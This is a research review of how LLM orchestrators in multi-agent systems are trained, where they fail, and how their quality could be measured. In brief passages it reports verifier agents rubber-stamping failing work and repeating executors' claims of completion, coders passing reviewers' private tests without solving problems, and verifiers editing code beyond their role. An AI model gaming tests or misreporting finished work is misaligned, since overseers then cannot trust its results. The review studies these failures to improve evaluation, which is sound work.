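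Of the industrial systems surveyed in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (May 2026), only Kimi K2.5 has a developer that explicitly discloses training its orchestrator this way. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of most commercial orchestrators' performance comes from similar training.

### What the training gained

*ToolOrchestra* has the clearest before-and-after comparison. With the same tools and models available, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 30.6 to 37.1 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many fields. Its score also rose from 68.9 to 76.3 on FRAMES, a test of factual questions, and from 72.3 to 80.2 on τ²-Bench, a test of function calling. The average cost per question on HLE and FRAMES fell from 27.6 cents to 9.2, so a larger budget can't explain the gain.

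However, Orchestrator-8B can also search and run code itself. The untrained model scored only 4.7 on HLE with those tools and no other models, so the team's score must come largely from the stronger models. But *ToolOrchestra* doesn't report how the trained model scores under the same conditions, so some of the gain could come from better searching.

*AOrchestra* rules this out because its orchestrator can only delegate or finish. The paper trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 2,000 orchestration records from Gemini 3 Flash and left the sub-agents, which also ran Gemini 3 Flash, unchanged. The system's score on GAIA rose from 57.0% to 68.5% (from 94 to 113 of 165 tasks). With Gemini 3 Flash as orchestrator it scored 80.0%, so the training closed half the gap. But the average cost per task rose from $0.36 to $0.68, and the trained model made 56% more attempts, so part of the gain may come from trying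 more often.

Xu and colleagues trained their small orchestrator by four methods with comparable budgets. The orchestrator and its sub-agents averaged 37% across four benchmarks with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and 70% with the evolutionary method. After REINFORCE training, the orchestrator chose almost evenly among its sub-agents, while after evolutionary training it favored the strong ones. The orchestrator outputs only a model and a role, so it can't have solved any of the problems itself.

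The Conductor averaged 72.4% on four benchmarks that matched its training, compared with 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of its sub-agents. Allowing Gemini five times as much output raised its score only to 67.6%. Nielsen and colleagues also retrained the Conductor without letting it write instructions, so every sub-agent was told only to solve the question. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fell from 64.3% to 58.6%, but the other three scores fell by less than one point each. Good instructions apparently matter most when a task has many requirements. A smaller Conductor, with 3 billion parameters, learned to pick the same sub-agents but did worse on LiveCodeBench, which Nielsen and colleagues attribute to its weaker instructions.

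The evidence for Agent Swarm is less direct. It scored 79.0% on broad searches, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. This comparison measures the benefit of having a trained team, not of training the orchestrator. *Kimi K2.5* also shows accuracy rising during training, but Moonshot AI switched from small sub-agents to larger ones during that time, which could explain part of the rise.

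### Gains from better instructions

New instructions leave the orchestrator's weights unchanged, so they can't make it a better problem-solver in general. Gao and colleagues, who built SwarmBench, tested such instructions with a method called SwarmExp. A language model reads records of earlier runs and writes three kinds of notes: workflows for a type of task, short practical tips, and descriptions of how well each sub-agent model performed. The orchestrator gets these notes with each new task.

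| Task | GPT-5.4 as orchestrator | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about many documents | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| Software failures | 10.0 | 16.4 |
| Long articles | 48.2 | 54.7 |
| Web searches | 38.7 | 41.6 |

Much of the benefit came from the descriptions of the sub-agents. Removing them lowered the average score by 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 for removing the tips and 1.2 for removing the workflows.

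Gao and colleagues also gave the notes from GPT-5.4's runs to four other orchestrators, and scores rose in 14 of 16 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, rising from 40.5 to 51.4 on long articles.

The notes came from runs on SwarmBench, so some may contain details of the test problems. Testing with notes from a different task avoids most of this risk. Claude Haiku 4.5's article-writing scores rose by 0.8 to 8.9 points with notes from any of the other three tasks, but its web search scores fell by 0.6 to 7.6 points with notes from other tasks. Some advice about leading a team seems to apply across tasks, but some is harmful outside the task it came from.

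*AOrchestra* revises the orchestrator's prompt over five rounds. In each round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 studied six runs, including their results and costs, and proposed changes. With a mixed pool of sub-agents, the GAIA score rose from 72.1% to 75.2%, while the average cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57. The rise is only five tasks out of 165, which could be luck. The same orchestrator scored 80.0% when all its sub-agents ran Gemini 3 Flash, so having a choice of models didn't improve accuracy, even with the revised prompt.

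The context the orchestrator passes to its sub-agents can matter more. In *AOrchestra*, a team of agents scored 86% on 50 GAIA questions when sub-agents received only their instruction, 84% when they also received everything the orchestrator had seen, and 96% when the orchestrator selected the relevant parts. The sub-agents' model, tools and system prompt were the same each time.

### Learning to orchestrate or learning the pool

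The Conductor's prompt identifies its sub-agents only by number, so it has to learn by trial what each one is good at. This knowledge would be useless if the numbers referred to different models. Nielsen and colleagues retrained the Conductor on random selections of sub-agents, and it then worked well when given only the open models. But every selection came from the same seven models, so this didn't test the Conductor with unfamiliar ones.

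The tests also included unfamiliar tasks. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the Conductor scored 66.7%, compared with 46.7% for its best sub-agents alone. But this test limited each model to 4,096 tokens of output with minimal reasoning, so a team taking up to five steps could produce much more output than a single model. Without those limits, the Conductor's lead over GPT-5 shrank to 2.5 percentage points (93.3% against 90.8%), less than one question out of 30.

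Nielsen and colleagues also put untrained frontier models in the Conductor's place, with only the three strongest sub-agents to coordinate. They had found that GPT-5 did worse with all seven because it gave important jobs to the weaker ones.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 leading | Gemini 2.5 Pro leading | Trained Conductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming, in training) | 67.4 | 70.3 | 83.9 |
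| AIME (mathematics, unseen) | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| BigCodeBench (programming, unseen) | 33.1 | 35.1 | 37.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, unseen) | 86.4 | 87.6 | 87.5 |

Most of the Conductor's advantage is on the benchmark it trained for. On the unseen tasks, it leads Gemini only on BigCodeBench, by about four problems out of 148. Matching Gemini is still impressive for a much smaller model, but the training doesn't seem to have produced a generally better orchestrator.

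Another test suggests that much of the Conductor's success comes from choosing among different models. With the full pool, it averaged 72.9% on the three unseen benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for GPT-5 alone. When GPT-5 did every step, the Conductor's average fell to 69.8%, leaving only about a quarter of that gain. Part of the drop may have occurred because its briefs suited GPT-5 less well than the usual mix of models.

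Trinity may depend even more on information about its particular pool of models. A simple classifier can identify which of the four training benchmarks a question comes from, with perfect accuracy, using the internal state of Trinity's small model. Trinity could therefore do well just by recognizing the benchmark and calling the model that is best at it. Xu and colleagues also ran Trinity with a single model in all three roles, which allows a rough check. Using GPT-5 for programming and general knowledge, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for mathematics and general reasoning, would give an average of 69.1%. Trinity scored 70.4% when it was free to choose, and 66.0% with GPT-5 throughout. Assigning one model to each benchmark could therefore provide about 70% of the benefit of choosing models, though this estimate is slightly high because the best models were picked using the test results.

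On unseen tasks, Trinity beat its best sub-agent by one question out of 30 on AIME and about three out of 198 on GPQA Diamond, and tied with it on BigCodeBench. These results are only weak evidence of a transferable skill.

*ToolOrchestra* provides much better evidence, because it tests Orchestrator-8B with models it was not trained with, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, and gives it a description of each. Orchestrator-8B scored 22.0 on HLE, compared with 12.6 for the untrained Qwen3-8B, 73.8 against 34.9 on FRAMES, and 48.8 against 38.3 on τ²-Bench. All three gains are larger than with the original pool, so Orchestrator-8B can't simply have memorized which models to call. Training with varied tools and prices probably taught it to use the descriptions. But the search and code tools were unchanged, and better searching could explain part of the gain, especially on FRAMES, whose questions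 require looking up facts. Testing Orchestrator-8B with the basic tools alone would show how large that part is.

Kimi K2.5's results with an unfamiliar pool are less encouraging. Its training included broad searches, analysis of long documents and large-scale file downloads, yet it came eighth or ninth of ten orchestrators on SwarmBench's versions of these tasks. It may have learned to lead its own earlier checkpoints in Moonshot AI's harness, but not other models in a different one. It came second on software failures and the treasure hunt, but every model did badly on both. Without scores for K2.5 from before its orchestration training, it is impossible to tell whether the training helped on SwarmBench.

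### Whether the best problem-solvers orchestrate best

If orchestrating depended only on general ability, the models that do best alone should also do best as orchestrators. *ToolOrchestra* allows this comparison on HLE for six general-purpose models. When working alone, the models had the basic tools but could not call other models.

| Model | Alone | Leading the original pool | Leading the new pool |
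|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1 | 21.2 | 16.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19.8 | 34.6 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.0 | 32.8 | 14.7 |
| Llama-Nemotron-49B | 6.8 | 25.8 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.7 | 30.6 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 19.7 | 13.2 |
| Orchestrator-8B (trained) | – | 37.1 | 22.0 |

With the original pool, GPT-5 ranked first of the six untrained models when working alone but fifth when orchestrating. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order, is only 0.37 across all six models but 0.9 without GPT-5. The low correlation depends almost entirely on one model, so it isn't strong evidence that orchestrating is a separate skill.

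GPT-5 did badly because it gave GPT-5 mini, a weaker model from the same vendor, most of the work it delegated. In the new pool, which contains neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5 mini, the rank correlation for all six models is 0.89. These figures are rough because they cover only six models, but apart from GPT-5's heavy delegation to GPT-5 mini, the stronger problem-solvers were mostly the better orchestrators.

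That habit still matters, because no test of GPT-5 working alone would have revealed it. In a similar case from the Conductor experiments, GPT-5 scored 82.9% on LiveCodeBench when working alone but only 67.4% when it led a team that included GPT-5 itself. Nielsen and colleagues think it misjudged the other models, for example by overrating Claude Sonnet 4 at this kind of programming. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models may judge their sub-agents better.

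The success of small orchestrators doesn't show that general ability is unimportant, because developers trained the small models for the job and only prompted the large ones. In *AOrchestra*, Gemini 3 Flash scored 11.5 points higher as orchestrator than the 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it. The larger Conductor also beat the smaller one after the same training.

The evidence that orchestrators can improve without becoming better problem-solvers is strong, since both Trinity's training and SwarmExp's notes achieved this. The evidence for a general orchestration skill, separate from other abilities, is much weaker. Good orchestration seems to require both general ability and sound judgement about the sub-agents, much of which is knowledge of a particular pool. If so, replacing the sub-agents may undo some of the gains from training, and developers should retest the orchestrator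 with the new ones.

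## Why orchestrators differ when their sub-agents are identical

Two orchestrators with the same sub-agents can differ only in what they decide, write and accept during a run. Small differences here can produce large differences in scores, because many tasks fail if any one part fails.

Researchers have studied the causes in two ways. Some have changed one step of a run, such as the brief, kept the rest the same and measured the effect. Others have read the records of failed runs to find what went wrong. Reading records works well for finding possible causes but not for measuring how much each one matters, because a failed run usually contains several mistakes, some of them harmless.

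### What the records of failed runs show

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a widely used list of failures. Six experts read 150 records of multi-agent runs and grouped the problems into 14 types. A language model whose labels agreed well with human experts' then labelled 1,642 records from seven frameworks. The totals below add up the published shares for each type.

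| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps, not noticing that the task is finished, ignoring the task's requirements |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning, drifting off the task, guessing instead of asking |
| Verification | 24% | Checking wrongly, checking too little, stopping too early |

The mistakes in the largest category come more from the harness than from the orchestrator. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, two of the frameworks, human developers fixed the roles and the order of work in advance, so a flaw in that design would hurt any model in charge. But an orchestrator that creates its own sub-agents also writes their roles and decides when the work is finished, so in that case the same mistakes come from the orchestrator.

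The shares are out of date, since the models were mostly GPT-4o and others of its generation. More than a third of the records also come from one framework solving mathematics problems. Cemri and colleagues' experiments on ChatDev are less dated. With GPT-4o as the model throughout, clearer role descriptions raised the success rate by 9.4%, and an extra step that checked the program against the user's overall aim raised it by 15.6%.

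Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents work for different people or organizations and hold private files, and some have conflicting interests. The cooperative scenarios resemble orchestration. In the legal ones, for example, a lead agent prepares a document with specialists' help. The paper lists 20 types of failure but makes no claims about how common each is.

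The next table puts the possible causes in the order of a run. "Tested" means that researchers changed this step and measured the result.

| Step | How orchestrators can differ | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the task | Separating parts that depend on each other | Cost of bad cuts tested, differences between models inferred |
| Deciding whether to delegate | Using a team for work that one agent does better | Partly tested |
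| Writing the brief | Leaving out facts or adding irrelevant ones | Tested |
| Knowing the sub-agents | Giving a job to one that can't do it | Tested |
| Passing results on | Not forwarding what another sub-agent needs | Tested |
| Checking returns | Accepting wrong results | Tested, with mixed results |
| Reconciling conflicts | Following the majority or ignoring a contradiction | Mostly inferred |
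| Revising | Keeping an answer after the facts change | Inferred |

### Dividing and handing out the work

How an orchestrator divides a task determines how much information its sub-agents must later exchange. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the data for 30 algorithmic problems among teams of 2 to 100 agents and compared them with one agent that had all the data. On problems like finding a maximum, where each agent can report the largest number in its share, a pair of GPT-OSS-120B agents had a success rate 15% lower than the single agent's. On problems like sorting, where any piece of data may affect any other, a pair's success rate was 49% lower, and teams of 50 never succeeded.

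An orchestrator that separates closely dependent parts of a task therefore gives its sub-agents work they will probably do badly. But Liu and colleagues divided the tasks themselves, so their results don't show that some models divide tasks better than others.

Orchestrators may differ partly because some delegate too often. In August 2026, Quesma, a software company, had Claude Fable 5 direct three other Claude models on 89 command-line tasks, with five attempts at each. Attempts with three to five hand-offs succeeded 90% of the time, while those with six or more succeeded 50% of the time and cost nearly four times as much. Quesma blames excessive delegation, but the extra hand-offs could also be a result of failure, because an orchestrator delegates again when an attempt is going badly.

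Whether to delegate depends on how well one agent would do alone. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divided the work among three roles with separate permissions. A planner reads the full requirements but can't edit anything, an executor does the work from a brief, and a verifier accepts or rejects it. With Gemini 3 Flash in every role, the team and a single agent scored about the same on average over 155 tasks. The team scored 15.7 points higher on the fifth of tasks where the single agent did worst. It scored about 7 to 10 points lower on the three-fifths where the single agent did best.

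An orchestrator that can tell these tasks apart in advance has an advantage, though probably a smaller one than these figures suggest. Kim and colleagues grouped the tasks by single-agent score, then compared those same scores with the team's. If the single agent was merely unlucky on a task, that task falls into the bottom group, and the team then seems to have helped.

Models don't seem to decide whether to involve another agent by estimating the benefit. Shekkizhar et al. varied whether the task named the colleague who held a missing document. The lead agent tended to ask when the colleague was named, but otherwise it often contacted nobody, even though it could list all its colleagues and what they offered. Models also differ widely in how readily they delegate. In tests by Ding et al., GPT-5.6 Sol delegated unnecessarily far more often than Kimi K3.

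A sub-agent usually can't recover information that the orchestrator leaves out of its brief. *PerspectiveGap*, by Sun and colleagues, tests briefing alone. A model gets a list of two to six roles, such as a coder and a reviewer, and 7 to 13 shuffled pieces of information. It has to give each role exactly the pieces that role needs, in one version by listing their numbers and in another by writing the briefs. One piece is a distractor, such as advice on writing prompts, that is useful to the orchestrator but to none of the sub-agents.

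GPT-5.5 got everything right 62.0% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 42.7% and Claude Fable 5 31.4%. Models often left out background that several roles needed. Reviewers didn't receive it 17% to 45% of the time, depending on the kind of team. Models also gave roles too much information, which can be just as harmful. For example, a coder who sees the reviewer's private tests can write a program that passes them without solving the problem.

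The all-or-nothing scoring magnifies the gaps between models. If each case required ten independent decisions, a model that got 95% of them right would pass 60% of cases, and one that got 84% right would pass only 17%. A single missing fact can also ruin a real task, but many surplus facts are harmless. Sun and colleagues didn't run the briefs, so they can't say which mistakes would have mattered.

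The scoring of written briefs also checks for distinctive phrases from the original pieces, so it penalizes paraphrase. This may be why Claude Fable 5 scored lower when it wrote briefs (24.1%) than when it listed numbers (38.6%). The penalty doesn't explain GPT-5.5's lead, because GPT-5.5 also led when listing numbers, with 55.5%.

Experiments that run sub-agents, such as *AOrchestra*'s test of selected context, confirm that the content of a brief can change the result. The evidence from *TeamBench* is less clear. Adding a planner raised the average score by 2.4 points, and *Global Coherence* (2026), a reanalysis of runs by six models on 28 *TeamBench* tasks, found that removing the planner lowered the pass rate by 11 to 14 points. A planner seems to help, but the choice of model for that role may not matter much. When Kim and colleagues tried three models in all 27 combinations of the three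 roles, the planners' results were too close to tell apart.

One reason may be that the executors used little of what the planners wrote. The planners' messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24% of those terms appeared in the executors' commands and their outputs. The true loss is smaller, since an executor can meet a requirement without repeating its wording.

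An orchestrator also has to send a good brief to a sub-agent that can do the job. In the SwarmBench experiments, notes on what each sub-agent model was good at raised scores. Even when all the sub-agents run the same model, they may have different tools, and they can be wrong about what those tools allow. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, an agent whose browser tool was off reported that it had no web access, although it could have fetched web pages with shell commands. Other agents tended to accept such mistaken reports and stop trying. An orchestrator that knew what a shell can do would have asked the agent again.

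### Passing results between sub-agents

Some facts matter only in combination, and a sub-agent that holds just one of them can't tell that it matters. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested groups of agents on HiddenBench, a set of 65 "hidden profile" tasks like the fish puzzle described earlier. In one task, four agents must choose an evacuation route. One is told that the river is just below the bridge, and another is told that a dam upstream is about to release water. The two facts rule out the bridge only when combined.

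Averaged over 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. To find the cause, Li and colleagues made every agent state everything it knew in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could reason well with the facts but had not shared them. This gain may not be typical, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the full benchmark without this requirement.

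Larger groups did not solve the problem. Discussion added 34.8 percentage points with three agents but only 0.6 with seven. *Consilience* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of task, also warns that more agents or rounds of discussion don't guarantee better reasoning.

HiddenBench's result suggests how an orchestrator could make a difference, although the benchmark doesn't include one. An orchestrator would learn about the river and the dam if it asked each sub-agent for all the relevant facts, but not if it asked only for a recommendation. It would also have to forward those facts to any sub-agent whose work depends on them. Ren and colleagues tested this forwarding step more directly by adding one missing transfer to each plan, and the real results improved.

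Models differ a lot in how well they exchange information in a group. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67.1% accuracy after discussion, while GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from it. A model's accuracy when given all the facts did not reliably predict how well it would do in a group. Agents in the best groups pointed out when a fact was new to them and asked for more. Every agent in a group ran the same model, so these differences reflect both how well a model draws out information and how readily it volunteers what it knows.

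### Checking what comes back

A simple calculation shows how much checking can matter. Suppose a task has five parts and succeeds only if all five are right. Sub-agents get each part right 70% of the time. The orchestrator catches a fraction *c* of the wrong results and has each of those parts done once more. The chance that a part ends up right is

p = 0.7 + 0.3 × c × 0.7 = 0.7 + 0.21c

and the whole task succeeds with probability p⁵.

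| Errors caught | Each part ends up right | Whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.8% | 49% |
| 40% | 78.4% | 30% |
| None | 70.0% | 17% |

The best of these orchestrators succeeds almost three times as often as the worst with exactly the same sub-agents.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, including those on the second try, and that the orchestrator never rejects a right answer. If a sub-agent always fails on the same hard parts, a second try is useless and all three orchestrators succeed 17% of the time. If the five parts always succeed or fail together, for example because they all rely on one source, checking matters much less, and the success rates are 87%, 78% and 70%.

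False alarms reduce the benefit too. If the orchestrator also rejects a fraction *f* of the right answers and has those parts redone, then

p = 0.7 + 0.21(c − f)

If an orchestrator catches 80% of errors but also rejects 20% of right answers, the task succeeds 38% of the time instead of 49%. An orchestrator that rejects results at random rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate (*c* = *f*), so its retries don't raise the success rate.

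Real models vary over much of this range. In *TeamBench*, GPT-5.4 Mini accepted 36% of failing work, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 60% and Gemini 3 Flash accepted 77%. The comparison is reasonably fair because each model judged work from the same nine combinations of planner and executor. If we use these rates in the example and assume no false alarms, 40%, 30% and 23% of tasks succeed. The true figures would be somewhat lower, since the verifiers also rejected up to 19% of good work. Haiku often approved work without looking at the evidence, and Gemini often repeated the executor's claim that the job was done.

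These rates exclude runs in which the verifier gave no verdict. Including them lowers the overall share of bad work accepted from 49% to 22%, but a missing verdict is not good evidence of careful checking.

Adding a verifier doesn't always improve the result. When Kim and colleagues removed the verifier from the all-Gemini team, the average score rose by 5.5 points, but *Global Coherence* found that pass rates across six models were 11 to 12 points lower without one. The two analyses used different measures, and some of that drop may occur only because *TeamBench*'s default grader requires a sign-off that the verifier is supposed to write. Still, the all-Gemini team's verifier was the model that accepted the most bad work, and such a verifier may well do more harm than good.

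In Quesma's run, the orchestrator could choose whether to have another model review the work. Attempts with a review succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 43% for those without one. Quesma concedes that the gap is partly a selection effect, because the orchestrator asked for a review only when it thought the work was finished.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source unprompted to check another agent's factual claim. Their labelling was partly automatic and may have missed some cases. But if the finding is roughly right, current models hardly differ in how often they repeat a search unprompted. They may still differ in how well they spot problems when reading a sub-agent's report.

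### Reconciling conflicts and revising

An orchestrator with good reports still has to combine them into one answer. Liu and colleagues classified a sample of *Silo-Bench* runs, about half of which had succeeded. In 37% of the sample, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough others. In 30% they ended with different answers, and in 29% they had all the data but miscalculated. Some runs had more than one of these problems. In a run with 100 agents, 86 agreed on one number and the rest gave 11 other numbers.

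In *Silo-Bench*, Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but can't combine what they learn. This seems to contradict HiddenBench, where agents combined facts well once they had them. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. HiddenBench agents choose between a few options based on a short list of facts, while *Silo-Bench* agents must calculate an exact answer from data held by up to 100 agents. The most common failure in *Silo-Bench* is also a failure to collect information, as when one agent submitted a wrong total after contacting 28 of its 100 teammates.

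On the *Silo-Bench* problems with the most dependencies, teams did worse when a leader emerged, because the leader had to process too much data. An orchestrator that reads everything could create the same bottleneck.

Most evidence on outright disagreement comes from individual cases. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team in which criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, later agents made a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. Noticing a contradiction may not be enough. One of Shekkizhar and colleagues' shopping agents noticed that a warehouse list showed available stock, contrary to the seller's claim, but still gave up on the purchase.

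In one experiment, Li and colleagues told some agents to disagree with the others. With one such agent in a group of four, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23% to 49%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89% to 31%. The experiment covered only three tasks, but the results suggest that no single rule for handling disagreement works for every model. None of these studies gave different orchestrators the same conflicting reports, which would be a direct test.

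The evidence on revising is also indirect. Orchestrators in ClawArena-Team kept old answers after files had changed, and Shekkizhar and colleagues often saw lead agents submit their work while other agents were still preparing replies. Early submission was more common in larger teams. This behavior looks like poor management, but an orchestrator might also overlook a correction buried in a very long context.

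### Causes that only look like orchestration

A better score under a new orchestrator may come from the orchestrator's own knowledge or work. When Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced the lead agent, scores changed significantly, but when they replaced the specialists, gains and losses roughly balanced. The lead's effect may partly reflect how much it writes rather than how well it leads, because it writes the final document and their grading favors longer documents. A lead that contacts nobody can still score well if it writes at length from its own files.

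*TeamBench* shows that a team's final score may not reveal who did the work. Kim and colleagues compared teams whose roles were set only in the prompt with teams whose roles were enforced by permissions. Their pass rates were statistically indistinguishable, but verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times in the prompt-only teams and 72 times in the teams with enforced roles.

Context length can have a similar effect. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, a team's quality advantage almost disappeared once the work fitted into one agent's context. Xiong and colleagues gave all sub-agents in ClawArena-Team the same context budget, but the orchestrators' effective context depended on the model. An orchestrator with a larger context can retain every report and correction, so it may seem better at aggregation without having better judgement. This distinction may not matter to a buyer, who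 gets the larger context with the model, but it matters to anyone measuring coordination.

Refusals are harder to classify. In Quesma's run, a safety filter blocked Claude Opus 5 on three security tasks every time the orchestrator delegated them. Opus 5 solved the same tasks in all six attempts when Quesma gave them to it directly. Three tasks are 3.4% of the benchmark, which is more than the gap between many adjacent models on a leaderboard. Quesma suspects that a request to find a secret looks more suspicious without the original context, but did not test this. If that is right, a fuller brief might have prevented the refusals, so they are partly the orchestrator's fault. But if the filter reacts to the fact that a request is delegated, the refusals don't reflect the orchestrator's skill.

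A model may also do well because it is familiar with the harness. Shekkizhar and colleagues ran Claude models only in Claude Code and GPT models only in Codex, so replacing a Claude lead with a GPT lead also changes the harness. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of model and software.

Finally, an orchestrator may work better with sub-agents from its own family, either because it trusts them more, as GPT-5.5 seemed to trust GPT-5.4, or because its briefs suit them. The available comparisons show no large advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than Opus 4.5 at leading copies of Sonnet 4.5. In *TeamBench*, a Google planner with an Anthropic executor and verifier passed 26.7% of runs, compared with 22.7% for an all-Anthropic team, a difference of only three runs in 75. The ranking of the 27 combinations also changed considerably from one repetition to the next.

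## How to design a measure of orchestrator quality

Better recall, a familiar harness, a larger budget and sub-agents from the same family can each make a model look like a good orchestrator. Statistical analysis can't separate these causes afterwards unless the experiment varied them or held them constant, so an evaluator has to control for most of them in the design. The hypothetical evaluation below compares five models as orchestrators and combines precautions that existing benchmarks have mostly used one at a time.

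### The claim to test

Before running anything, the evaluator writes down a claim specific enough to test, such as that model A completes more document-search tasks than model B with the same sub-agents, harness and budget, on average over several kinds of sub-agent. "Model A is the best orchestrator" is too vague. The evaluator also writes down the smallest difference worth knowing about, which in this example is 5 percentage points.

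The wording determines which variation counts as error. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured how far the rankings on agent benchmarks reflect lasting differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in one particular harness, scored 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the models themselves, regardless of harness, scored only 0.15 to 0.84. A good fit between a model and a harness benefits someone buying both, but it misleads someone comparing models. The same applies to an orchestrator that happens to suit its pool.

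The claim also covers document searches in general, not just the ones in the test. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance that the US standards agency published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all questions like them. Claims about all such questions need wider error margins, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the larger group.

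### Tasks that need a team

A program generates 800 archives, each with about 3 million tokens of filings, minutes and emails from 40 fictitious companies. One task might ask for every director who sits on two boards at once. The program also produces the right answer, as the programs behind ClawArena-Team do.

Each agent has a context of 200,000 tokens and each task a limit of 30 minutes, so one agent can't read the whole archive. It might still find the answer with a few lucky searches. The evaluator therefore runs the strongest of the five models alone on 100 pilot tasks and enlarges the archives until that model rarely finishes. Enlarging the archives is better than discarding the tasks that the single agent solved, since it solves some of those by luck.

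The measure should include four types of document search: tasks with independent parts, tasks where each step depends on the one before (such as tracing who ultimately owns a company), tasks where documents conflict, and tasks where a correction arrives halfway through. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. The benefit here would be smaller because these four types are much more alike than nine benchmarks.

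The tasks should also be hard enough that the best orchestrators fail some, but not so hard that nearly every orchestrator fails, as in SwarmBench's treasure hunt.

MS-Eval also tests whether the orchestrator works alone when it should. To test this, the evaluator can add 100 short tasks that one agent finishes easily, give the orchestrator reading tools for those tasks, and report separately how often it still starts sub-agents.

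### Keeping the orchestrator out of the work

In the main test, the orchestrator can start sub-agents, write to them, read their reports and submit an answer, but it can't open or search the archive. The companies are fictional, so it also can't recall their directors from training, as it could with the real facts in most search benchmarks.

The remaining loophole is that sub-agents could paste whole documents into their reports, which would let an orchestrator with a long context do the reading itself. The harness therefore cuts off each report at 2,000 tokens, a limit disclosed to everyone in advance. This will sometimes remove useful material, but the same limit applies to every orchestrator.

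Two extra measurements show what each orchestrator contributes by itself:

- It answers every task with no sub-agents at all. The score should be close to zero. If any orchestrator gets a task right this way, the evaluator drops that task for all five. Subtracting the unaided score from the team's score would be worse, because the team might have solved the same tasks anyway.
- On 100 tasks, it receives a complete set of correct reports and only has to combine them. If A leads B by as much here as in the full test, A may simply be better at combining results, and its briefs may be no better than B's.

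Without the first measurement, a result like Qwen3-30B's mathematics score in SwarmBench is hard to interpret.

### Four pools

| Pool | Sub-agents | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Copies of one small open model | Briefs for sub-agents that need detailed guidance |
| Strong | Copies of one large open model | Whether an advantage lasts when sub-agents need little guidance |
| Mixed | Five models from different developers, two of them unreleased | Choosing among unfamiliar sub-agents |
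| Unreliable | The weak pool with planted faults | Checking what comes back |

Open models are preferable because the evaluator can store them and be sure they don't change. The weak and strong pools should come from developers with no orchestrator in the test, so that no orchestrator coordinates models from its own developer. In the mixed pool, the harness hides the models' names and gives a short description of each, based on measured results. The test includes the two unreleased models because an orchestrator may have learned about particular sub-agents in training, as Sakana AI's Conductor probably did.

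In the unreliable pool, the harness damages one report in five. It changes a figure, deletes the last third, or replaces the findings with a statement that the search is complete and found nothing. The evaluator knows where every fault is, so they can count how many the orchestrator catches and how many good reports it rejects. But planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the evaluator should copy faults from records of real runs.

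The evaluator randomly assigns each task to one of four pools, with 200 tasks per pool, and all five orchestrators do the task with that pool. This takes 4,000 runs. Running every task with every pool would take 16,000. The evaluator would learn more about individual tasks, but not enough to justify the extra runs.

### A common harness and the native ones

Published estimates of how much the harness affects scores seem to contradict each other. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organizing scattered information, no harness raised or lowered the average score by more than 0.7 points, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness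 and 34% in another.

A harness may have little effect on average and still have a large effect on one model. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents in two harnesses. In a minimal harness that they wrote themselves, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4%. In the harness that DeepSWE-preview had trained in, the scores were 34.9% and 34.4%, which reduced Devstral-2's lead from 32 points to half a point.

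The evaluator therefore writes a small common harness that no model can have trained in, and uses it for all 4,000 main runs. On 200 of the tasks, each orchestrator also runs in its developer's own harness, with the same pools. If A leads in both, the harness probably doesn't explain its lead. If A leads only in the common one, the evaluator should report that and not average the two results. If a developer's harness accepts only that developer's models as sub-agents, the result is a system score and doesn't belong in the comparison of orchestrators.

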